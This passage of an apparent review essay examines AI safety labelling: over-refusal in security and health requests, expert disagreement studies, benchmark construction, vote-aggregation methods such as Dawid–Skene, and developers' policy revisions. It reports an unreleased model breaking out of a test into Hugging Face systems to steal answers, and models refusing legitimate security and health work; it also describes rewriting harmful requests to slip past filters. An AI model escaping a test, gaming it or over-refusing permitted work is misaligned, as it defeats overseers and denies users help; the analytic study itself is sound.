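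More recent evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was trying to steal the answers to the test, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's usual cloud model then refused to help investigate the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run itself.

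Bianco, who works for the security vendor Cisco Talos, argues that such refusals mostly hurt defenders, because attackers can choose models with few restrictions. If so, wrongly marking a security request as harmful does defenders considerable harm and provides little protection against attackers. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the most restricted models can do, because attackers who are refused can't get that help from another model.

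It is harder to say which of these refusals were errors. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found a security flaw in the author's own product before safeguards stopped it. The author, a senior engineer on the product, considered the refusal absurd. It was over-refusal under a policy that allows owners to repair their own software, but it may have been correct under one that requires proof of identity before certain security work.

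According to InternetUA, even professionals verified by Anthropic or OpenAI complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on a third. If the policy stayed the same, some of these responses must have followed it less well than others. But developers also change their filters without notice, so users cannot tell whether a different response is an error or the result of a new rule.

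## Medical and mental health requests

When annotators label a biology or security request, they mostly guess whether the user will hurt someone else, but with a health request the person at risk is often the user. Checking the user's identity helps little, because the answer may endanger even someone who describes their own symptoms honestly. A refusal can also do harm, since a frightened person who gets no help from a chatbot may not ask anyone else. Clinicians could settle some hard labels, but they follow different professional frameworks and disagree about what a good reply looks like.

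### When refusing does harm

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* that about a third of US adults use AI tools for health information or advice, often because they struggle to reach or afford ordinary care. Health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot peak in the evening, when care is hardest to get. Refusals therefore often affect people with few alternatives. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that users who are repeatedly refused may turn to less reliable sources.

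The stakes are higher in a crisis. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out that a distressed user can experience a generic disclaimer as a rejection, and that a model may fail to direct the user to urgent help if it declines to engage. One psychiatrist in their study worried about replies that contain nothing dangerous but are so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again.

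Neither team followed users after a refusal, so the size of this harm is unknown. Sending everyone to emergency care is not a safe default either. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of how urgent the case was.

Developers can also train models to respond to distress without refusing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. The company reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of its own "desired behavior", a standard that other clinicians might have set differently.

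### Harmful requests, unsafe answers and unsupported answers

Papers on medical AI use words such as "safety" and "over-refusal" for three different judgments. A request is harmful if the policy forbids the model to fulfil it. An answer is unsafe if it could hurt the person who follows it or if it leaves someone in danger without help. An answer is clinically unsupported if it recommends something that medical evidence does not back. The invented exchanges below show that each label can apply without the other two.

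| Exchange | Harmful request? | Unsafe answer? | Unsupported answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to hide extreme dieting from their family, and the model expresses concern and offers support | Yes | No | No |
| A user writes that they can't go on, and the model replies that it cannot discuss this | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks what helps a cold, and the model recommends a harmless herb that has no proven effect | No | No | Yes |
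| A user asks whether to stop a long-term antidepressant today, and the model says that this is always fine | No | Yes | Yes |

Health-ORSC-Bench, a set of health requests for testing over-refusal, mixes these labels. One of its categories of harmful request, "unqualified medical advice", includes questions about medication doses without proper context. The danger in such questions usually comes from a bad answer rather than from harmful intent. The benchmark also uses a model to grade whether a response is safe, but the grader's rule describes what a request may contain or seek.

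### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues studied models' answers rather than users' requests. They wrote messages from fictional users with conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders, varying the severity and how openly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of these messages, for a total of 360 answers.

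Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. One specialised in children and adolescents, one in adults and one in both. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities:

- severity of potential harm
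- likelihood of potential harm
- correctness
- relevance
- active listening
- empathy
- boundaries, meaning how clearly the answer states the model's limits and advises professional help
- actionability, meaning how practical and encouraging the suggested steps are

The main agreement score was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between answers. All eight scores were below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. They ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, with 0.19 for severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which means less agreement than expected by chance.

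These scores overstate how much the psychiatrists usually disagreed. Their average harm ratings all fell between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 means no harm, and correlations tend to be low when there is so little real variation. This resembles the base-rate problem with kappa. The average distance between a rating and the mean of the three psychiatrists is easier to interpret. If two psychiatrists rate an answer 4 and the third rates it 5, this distance is 0.44.

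| Harm that a bad answer could do | Average distance from the mean rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm without suicidal intent | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encouraging avoidance in anxiety | 0.492 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforcing obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
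| Reinforcing a distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punishing behaviour linked to ADHD | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their figures show slightly more disagreement over answers about hallucinations, but the difference is too small to matter. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (p = 0.02), but with ten types to compare, a gap of that size is less surprising than the p-value suggests. The individual answers support the conclusion better, since suicide and self-harm accounted for a fifth of all answers but seven of the ten most disputed ones.

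### Clinical frameworks or unclear scales

The disagreements followed a consistent pattern, whereas careless rating would have produced scattered ones. Across all eight qualities, Rater A scored an answer higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was fairly content with an answer that contained nothing harmful. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. Rater C stressed cultural background and wanted answers to state outright that they came from an AI and not a professional, because the model has no way to determine who is reading or what help they have. Jafari and colleagues argue that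 these are three legitimate clinical frameworks, and that an average of the ratings may match none of them.

The regular pattern is good evidence that carelessness did not cause the disagreement, but weaker evidence that clinical frameworks did. Each framework had only one representative, so the study cannot separate the framework's influence from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also gave their reasons only after the fact, which makes those reasons less reliable.

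The wording of the boundaries scale could explain part of the sharpest disagreement. To score a 4, an answer must state the model's role clearly and recommend professional care when needed. A score of 2 is for an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI fits neither description. Rater A accepted such answers, while Rater C marked them down, and Rater C's scoring is closer to the written scale. Splitting the item into two questions might remove much of the conflict. People would still disagree about whether a chatbot should always identify itself, but a developer can settle that in the policy.

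The paper's interpretation of the harm ratings is also doubtful. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, which the paper takes as a strict clinician's view that the answers were dangerous. On the printed scales, however, 5 means no harm. Rater C may therefore have considered the answers less harmful than the other two raters did, or may have read the scales backwards, in which case some of the disagreement is simply error.

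### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. To check the grading, physicians judged whether responses met criteria such as asking for missing information or referring an emergency. The HealthBench paper reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that a model grader agreed with physicians about as often.

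*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each case was one conversation, one response and one criterion, and nearly every case had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they chose "met" 77% of the time, two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36.

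Graders disagreed more often when a conversation was unclear than when only the medical knowledge was uncertain. Physicians had separately sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% where the sole uncertainty was in the medical knowledge, close to the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

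Differences in how strict or lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, whereas the psychiatrists' personal leanings were clear. The tasks probably account for some of this difference, because a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy or boundaries.

HealthBench also contains very few crises. Rajkomar and colleagues had a model sort 18,707 consumer questions from six health benchmarks. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 and self-harm in 36. HealthBench and two sets of fitness-tracker questions together supplied only nine of the 73 and five of the 36. Agreement in HealthBench is therefore weak evidence of agreement on messages from suicidal users, where clinical frameworks may matter most.

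Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the psychiatrists graded the same item twice, so some apparent disagreement between experts could come from individual experts being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a breast biopsy study in which pathologists who re-examined samples with borderline abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Two oncologists and treatment claims

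In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the narrower question of whether evidence supports a proposed cancer treatment. They created 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. In 300 cases, they planted a problem, such as a drug that does not suit the tumour's genetics or a missing detail about the patient. The reference labels were "supported", "partially supported" (a reasonable option that an oncologist should review), "unsupported" and "insufficient information".

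Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the 500 cases. The team chose 30 of these because AI systems disagreed about them. Oncologist A matched the reference label on all 50 and Oncologist B on 34, so the two agreed on 68% of cases, with a kappa of 0.553. Agreement on all 500 cases would probably be higher, because the team deliberately included difficult cases in the sample.

Oncologist B agreed with 19 of Oncologist A's 20 "unsupported" labels and 8 of the 10 "partially supported" ones, but only 6 of the 10 "supported" and 1 of the 10 "insufficient information" labels. In seven of the 16 disagreements, Oncologist A would not judge a treatment without details such as the patient's general fitness and earlier treatments, while Oncologist B considered the genetic evidence enough. In three others, they disagreed about whether an approved drug was also the best choice.

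The written definitions required the label "insufficient information" whenever a critical detail was missing. By that rule, Oncologist B made label errors, although the same judgments might be sensible in a clinic. The researchers kept the disagreements as data on where experts differ instead of adjudicating them.

Every case concerns evidence for a treatment and nobody in it is seeking to do harm, so none of this measures agreement about misuse. The paper's use of "over-refusal" makes this easy to miss, because it applies the term whenever a model fails to label a "partially supported" treatment correctly, even if the model is too permissive. In one set-up, GPT-4o approved 31 of 60 such treatments as fully supported, and the paper counts all 31 as over-refusals.

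### How Health-ORSC-Bench labels requests as benign

Zhang and colleagues took 2,306 harmful health requests from existing datasets and used the model Kimi-K2 to rewrite them into 39,886 supposedly harmless ones. Seven safety classifiers, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, then labeled the rewritten requests. The benchmark includes as "benign" the 31,920 requests that at least four classifiers labeled not harmful, so up to three classifiers could have labeled a "benign" request harmful.

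The rewriting instructions are a bigger problem. Under them, Kimi-K2 had to avoid language that might trigger content filters but "retain the original prompt intention". A model that follows them will disguise a harmful request instead of making it harmless. One "benign" example is a request, in ornate language, for a way to recolour images of skin so that they support an "illusory" story about pigment cells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that 15 models refused it because the phrase set off their misinformation filters. But the request reads like a plan to fake medical evidence, so refusing it could be correct.

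In the paper's human check, sixteen people with general health knowledge reviewed 196 of the harmful requests before any rewriting. The survey told them that the requests were harmful and asked which of seven categories fitted best, with "other" as an alternative. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.75 across four groups of annotators, which is respectable agreement, but only about the kind of harm. The paper reports no human review of the "benign" labels.

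The paper's own results also cast doubt on those labels. Another model, Grok-4, sorted the rewritten requests by intent into benign, dual-use and malicious, and the paper reports results for all three groups. If even some of Grok-4's malicious labels are correct, the benchmark contains requests that a model should refuse. These would be especially common in the "hard" subset, the requests that at least ten of 30 models refused.

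### What carries over to labels on requests

The agreement figures for the psychiatrists, the HealthBench physicians and the oncologists concern answers. These figures can help a developer decide how far to trust expert grades or a model grader trained to match them, but they do not measure how often clinicians would disagree about whether to refuse a request. The Health-ORSC-Bench figure concerns requests, but it only measures agreement about which type of harm they involve.

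A set of 30 questions about suicide comes closer to what a developer would need. McBain and colleagues had experts sort the questions by risk, then asked three chatbots each question 100 times. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. At intermediate risk, the chatbots' responses matched the experts' ratings poorly. *Beyond Simulations* later used the same questions to compare a mental health chatbot with GPT models.

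These experts rated the request itself, but a high risk rating does not necessarily mean that the model should refuse. A clinician can rate a question as very high risk and still want the model to keep talking with the user. Both studies counted direct answers, and that count alone does not distinguish a bare refusal from a reply that withholds dangerous detail and offers support.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more when a conversation left out relevant facts. The same is probably true of requests. Annotators who label a health request on its own usually know even less about the person who wrote it, and they also have to imagine the answer, so they may well disagree more than the physicians did.

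## How several judgments are combined into one label

A training run or a test usually needs one label per item, so a developer whose annotators disagree has to choose a rule for combining their judgments. The table shows the label that each of six rules gives to a request that two annotators mark harmful and a third marks acceptable. All three answered the same question under the same policy.

| Rule | What the dataset records | What it loses | Disagreement it suits |
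|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Harmful" | The dissenting vote and the reason for it | Occasional, unrelated mistakes |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | The likelier label, with a probability | Whether the dissenter erred or read the policy differently | Mistakes by annotators of unequal skill or care |
| Adjudication | The reviewer's decision | The original votes, unless the developer stores them | Unequal technical knowledge; ambiguous policy wording |
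| Required consensus | Nothing, because the item leaves the dataset | The disputed item | Any, if the developer can spare the items |
| An "uncertain" class | "Uncertain" | Which way the annotators leaned, and why | Missing information about the user |
| All votes kept | Two votes for "harmful", one for "acceptable" | The reasons, unless annotators write them down | Different values |

### Majority vote

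*AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a typical example of majority voting. Two contractors supplied three raters for each pair of request and response. Each rater decided whether the response violated the test's rules, and the majority answer became the label. MLCommons then used the labels to train the models that grade the test.

Voting works well when annotators make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of binary labels. If each errs at the same rate e and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

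(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80

This gives e = 0.113, or 11.3%. (The equation has a second solution, 88.7%, for annotators who are nearly always wrong.) A majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.035

Three votes therefore cut the error rate from 11.3% to 3.5%, and five would cut it to 1.2%. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and that their errors are independent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

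The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer. Under the policy, a contested item has no correct answer, so a larger majority shows only that a view is popular among the annotators.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Annotators who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes because they all read the same text. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List make this point about courts, where misleading evidence misleads the whole jury.

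Suppose a policy allows detailed dosing questions from verified clinicians, but annotators see only the message. They will probably all mark a clinician's question as harmful, and adding more annotators would not help. If they all mislabel 10% of requests for this reason and each errs independently on 1.4% of the rest, each annotator's total error rate is still 11.3%. Agreement between two annotators rises from 80% to 97.5%, but the error rate of a three-person majority vote also rises, from 3.5% to just over 10%. The developer would do better to show annotators the verification than to pay for more votes.

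Panels of model annotators have the same weakness. If the errors of k annotators have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent annotators:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. By the same calculation, an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

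*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, so its ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. Neither panel was labelling harmful requests, so the exact figures may not apply to that task, but a unanimous panel of models is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

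### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. A developer could weight annotators by accuracy, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels, which the developer is trying to find. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records by alternately estimating the labels and the error rates.

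As an example, three annotators, A, B and C, each label the same 200 requests. All three agree on 94. A alone differs from the other two on 22, B alone on 42 and C alone on 42. In each of these four groups, half of the majority labels are "harmful".

1. **Estimate the labels.** Start with the majority label for each request.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** Judged by those labels, A is wrong on 22 of 200 requests (11%), and B and C are wrong on 42 each (21%). The algorithm keeps separate rates for harmful and acceptable requests, but in this example they are equal.
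3. **Estimate the labels again.** When B and C outvote A, there are two possibilities. A is right and both others are wrong (0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039), or A is wrong and both others are right (0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069). The probability that A is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.
4. **Repeat.** Recalculate the error rates, counting each of these requests as 36% a success for A and 64% a failure, and treating the other requests in the same way. Then return to step 3, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

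| Round | A's error rate | B's and C's error rate | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 21% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 46% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 50.2% |
| Final | 5% | 30% | 78% |

From the third round on, the algorithm chooses A's label on all 22 requests. It can detect A's skill because A agrees with each of B and C on 68% of requests, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. If the final estimates are right, the majority labels were wrong on 11% of the requests, and A's labels alone would have been more accurate. The estimates change slowly after the third round, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

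Estimating separate error rates for each label makes a biased annotator's labels useful. Suppose a strict annotator marks 95% of harmful requests as harmful, but also 40% of acceptable ones. Their "harmful" label multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by only 2.4 (0.95 / 0.40), while their "acceptable" label multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by 12 (0.60 / 0.05).

How common each label is also affects whether the majority is likely to be right. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe an item that two of three annotators assign to a category covering only 20% of items. Given that percentage and the annotators' error rates, the majority has only an 11% chance of being right.

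Dawid–Skene's gain over majority vote depends on how much annotators differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a mix of expert and mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. A simpler method that gives each annotator a single weight did no better than majority vote. When the simulated annotators erred more on one category than on the other, Dawid–Skene's lead over majority vote grew to 8.7–10.8 points.

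*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) likewise found that learned weights helped when simulated judges differed in quality. But those judges made errors independently of one another, which real annotators of dual-use requests often don't.

### When generalists outvote a specialist

In the 200-request example, the algorithm could identify the best annotator because B and C mostly made different mistakes. Suppose instead that A is a chemist who labels every request correctly, while B and C are generalists who both overlook a dangerous step in the same 40 requests. Majority vote gets those 40 wrong. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority labels, so it estimates that A errs on 20% of requests and that B and C never err. Given those error rates, the majority label is certain to be correct whenever A disagrees with it, so further iterations don't change the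 estimates. The algorithm therefore ranks A as the worst annotator and assigns probability 1 to the 40 wrong labels.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) describes the same danger when one expert labels alongside novices. It deals with medical scans, where a biopsy can sometimes show who was right. Its method lets a developer state in advance how reliable each annotator is, which works like adding imaginary past labels, some right and some wrong, to that annotator's record. This helps only if the developer already knows who the specialist is, and a few imaginary labels would hardly matter against hundreds of items on which the generalists agree.

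Expertise also varies by subject. Raykar and colleagues assume that each annotator is equally reliable on all kinds of cases, although they note that some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of tumour. Under this assumption, a virologist who labels both biology and computer security requests would get a single set of error rates, probably too high for biology and too low for security.

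A simpler method is to have only specialists label technical items. MLCommons took a step in this direction by commissioning a psychiatry group at Stanford to label responses about suicide and self-harm, because ordinary annotators may miss unacceptable ones.

### Adjudication

An adjudicator looks at the item again instead of counting votes. *SafeTutors* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI tutors, follows a common sequence. In two of its labelling stages, two annotators discussed any disagreement and passed it to a senior researcher if they could not resolve it. In a third, three workers voted, and the senior researcher decided only the 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%) on which all three had chosen different labels.

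Discussion can bring out a fact that one annotator missed, but it also lets a confident or senior person sway the others. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests with images, describes a procedure that limits this influence. Two of five annotators label each item without seeing each other's decisions or any model's, and a language model labels it separately. If they disagree, a sixth annotator and a second language model each propose an answer. The other three of the five annotators then vote between the proposals without knowing who wrote which. Each disputed item therefore takes six people's time, which would be hard to sustain for a large training set.

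When teams can't review every item, their choice of what to review limits which errors they can find. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well models recognise mental health crises, a psychologist reviewed the 131 of 600 items on which the human labels differed from those of GPT and Claude models. Any error that the humans and models shared stayed in the other 469 items. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reserves its strongest raters for the 2.8% of cases that remain unresolved after a debate, which saves money but also misses any error that the other raters agree on.

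Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, partly avoid this problem by also checking cases on which all the models agreed. Three models labelled 37,660 pairs of Chinese requests and responses as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agreed, their label stood, and experts inspected a random 20% of these cases. Otherwise a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided, and experts inspected 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits. Three experts labelled each inspected case independently before discussing it, and their decision replaced the models'. In the 60% of two-to-one splits that no expert saw, Opus 4.8 could overrule the majority.

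Adjudicators may also discard items. For *EviSafe* (2026), a test for models that process images, reviewers examined 64 flagged records, corrected the labels of 45 and dropped 19. If the dropped records include contested items as well as badly made ones, the dataset makes the subject look more settled than it is.

Adjudication is the best of these methods for technical disagreements if the adjudicator knows the subject. It can also settle an ambiguous rule, but the next annotator will face the same ambiguity unless the developer writes the decision into the policy. If annotators differ over values, an adjudicator's label is one more opinion, though a consistent one.

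### Required consensus and "uncertain" labels

A developer can avoid choosing by keeping only the items on which everyone agrees, as the BioTIER team did with its biology requests. If three annotators each err independently on 11.3% of items, they will be unanimous on 70% of them, and only 0.2% of the unanimous labels will be wrong. But the developer loses the other 30% of the items, which are mostly the hard ones. Consensus also does not catch shared errors, since annotators who all lack the same fact will agree.

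An "uncertain" class keeps those items in the dataset. It suits requests that leave out who is asking, but the same label can cover different problems. Yang and colleagues labeled 465 records "disputed", about 1.2% of the total, and excluded them when calculating how often models gave unsafe responses. All 465 came from requests that the team had disguised to get around safeguards, and 365 involved encoded text. The label therefore seems to have been used mainly for responses that were hard to interpret, and rarely for disputes about what the policy should allow.

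Human disagreement is not the basis for the "controversial" class in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* either. Few items in the original data had that label, so the team created more:

1. Several Qwen models voted on whether each item was safe, with a small set of human labels as a guide.
2. The team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
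3. The classifiers trained on one half then labelled the other half. If the strict and loose classifiers disagreed about an item, it became "controversial".
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped to correct the remaining errors.

"Controversial" therefore means that an item falls between two thresholds the team chose. A request that biologists sharply disagree about would not get the label if both classifiers rated it safe with high confidence.

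Including the class in training still raised the F1 scores of a mid-sized version of the classifier, from 70.2 to 80.2 on OpenAI's moderation set and from 86.1 to 90.9 on Aegis. But the higher scores are the better of two results for each test set, one counting controversial items as safe and the other as unsafe. A developer has to choose between those settings before knowing which will work better.

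### Keeping every vote

A dataset can instead store all the votes so that the decision can be made later. Kraus and Kroll recommend this for questions that depend on personal beliefs. Ashrafi and colleagues stored the votes of their two oncologists, who also wrote down their clinical reasoning for every case.

Training on votes is straightforward. If seven of ten annotators call a request harmful, Raykar and colleagues' method would amount to putting ten copies of it into the training data, seven marked harmful and three acceptable. To test a model against the votes, Kraus and Kroll suggest measures such as cross-entropy:

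−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

where p is the share of annotators who chose "harmful" and q is the probability that the model gives to "harmful". With p = 0.7, the score is lowest, at 0.61, when the model also gives 0.7. A model that gives 0.99 scores 1.39, although it would get full marks if the test used only the majority label.

Storing each annotator's vote also lets a developer set different thresholds for different uses. If three annotators each err independently on 11.3% of items, a majority vote would miss 3.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 3.5% of acceptable ones. Flagging a request on a single "harmful" vote would miss only 0.1% of harmful requests but wrongly flag 30% of acceptable ones. A developer might accept that many false flags for questions about dangerous pathogens, but probably not for questions about medicine doses.

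The spread of votes is informative only if there are enough votes. If annotators as a whole were evenly split on a request, three of them chosen at random would still agree unanimously a quarter of the time. Kraus and Kroll collected about 16 answers to each of 50 questions on which two safety classifiers had disagreed. They asked people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based response, then averaged the answers, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 2 and "no" as 3. An average of 2 could mean that everyone answered "maybe" or that half answered "yes" and half "no", so averaging discarded some of the disagreement they had set out to preserve.

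Keeping every annotator's vote does not show which disagreements are mistakes and which reflect different values. It also only postpones the developer's choice of a rule for combining the votes, because the model still has to respond when a user sends a disputed request.

### What developers publish

Published accounts often give the number of annotators but leave out other steps. MLCommons reports three raters per item for *AILuminate*, but keeps secret how it combines the verdicts of its grading models, so that developers can't use the formula to get a perfect score. For a later test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled an initial 40 responses to measure agreement. A single reviewer labelled each of the remaining 819, so 95% of the set had no second label to compare or combine.

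Yang and colleagues explain their routing in unusual detail, but they withhold the internal policy, the instructions to the four models and the code that processed the models' verdicts. The released records contain the final label but not the individual votes, so outsiders can't tell whether three models agreed on a label, Opus 4.8 chose it or the experts decided. The Qwen team's account of its labelling omits the number of human annotators and the size of the human-labelled set that guided the models' votes.

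These accounts concern public tests or a safety classifier, and none describes how a company settles disagreements in the data it uses to teach its main chatbot when to refuse.

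## How developers rewrite the policy or change what is labelled

Voting and adjudication settle disagreements after annotators have given their labels. A developer can also rewrite a rule that annotators interpret differently, ask them to judge responses instead of requests, have a model apply the written policy, or let the correct label depend on who the user is.

### Rewriting the clause behind a disagreement

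To revise a policy, a developer collects the items on which annotators disagreed, reads the annotators' reasons to find the clause they understood differently, and rewrites that clause. For example, if a policy forbids "detailed" laboratory instructions and annotators split over answers that describe a method without quantities, the developer could rewrite the clause to forbid quantities but allow general descriptions. Annotators should then relabel every item that the old clause covered, including those on which they agreed, because the new wording may change those labels too.

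Disagreement between models, like disagreement between annotators, can help developers find a faulty clause. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, researchers had models write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. They scored how strongly the answers of twelve models favoured each value, then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five broke the Spec in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they answered alike. If five different answers all break a policy, there may be no answer that satisfies it.

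One recurring conflict, typical of dual-use requests, was between the Model Spec's instructions to assume good intentions and to avoid causing harm. Some risky topics are also missing from its list of restricted content. Graders could therefore fault a model whether it answered or refused.

The 9.7% figure requires two of three model graders to object to an answer, and it rises to 49.4% if one objection is enough. Five models can also break a clear rule, so the method suggests which clauses to examine but does not test whether new wording would bring agreement. It also provides little evidence about the most dangerous biology and chemistry requests, because safeguards stopped the models from writing many of them.

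Anthropic rewrote the rules for its safety classifier in 2026, after launching Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests redirected to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spelled out harmless uses in the new rules, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

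The 85% does not measure how many labels had been wrong, because Anthropic had blocked harmless biology questions on purpose. For many of those questions, the revision changed the reference label rather than correcting an error. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it does not report what share it misses. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

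### A published policy with a safety margin

Anthropic has also published the categories that Fable 5's computer security classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
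| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Lists like these prevent many disagreements among annotators. For example, studying malware is benign, while debugging it is prohibited. But two annotators can agree that a request is low-risk dual use and still not know whether the model should answer it. Anthropic blocks many such requests, and some benign ones, as a "safety margin" that makes it less likely to miss a dangerous one. Annotators can judge which category a request belongs to, but the developer has to set the size of the margin by deciding which errors to tolerate. A developer that records only "blocked" or "allowed" can't separate these two decisions, and would have to relabel its data whenever it changed the margin. Anthropic made such a change when it relaunched Fable 5 with a classifier that, it acknowledges, flags more harmless coding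 and debugging requests.

One rule classifies searching for software flaws as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find them, and low-risk otherwise. The request doesn't contain this information, so an annotator would have to know what competing models can do, and the correct label will change as those models improve.

### How safe completion works

OpenAI changed what it judges in training. To show how the older comply-or-refuse method can go wrong, Yuan and colleagues sent o3, which was trained with it, two requests for the same technical figures about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the blunter one. Given the engineering-style request, GPT-5, trained with the newer method, withheld the figures but pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered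 to draft a checklist.

OpenAI described the newer method, safe completion, in August 2025. It came with a new policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model refused if the request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, a response is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all count. For example, a model may describe common car theft methods in broad terms but may not explain how to carry them out. As under the Model Spec, the model should still refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

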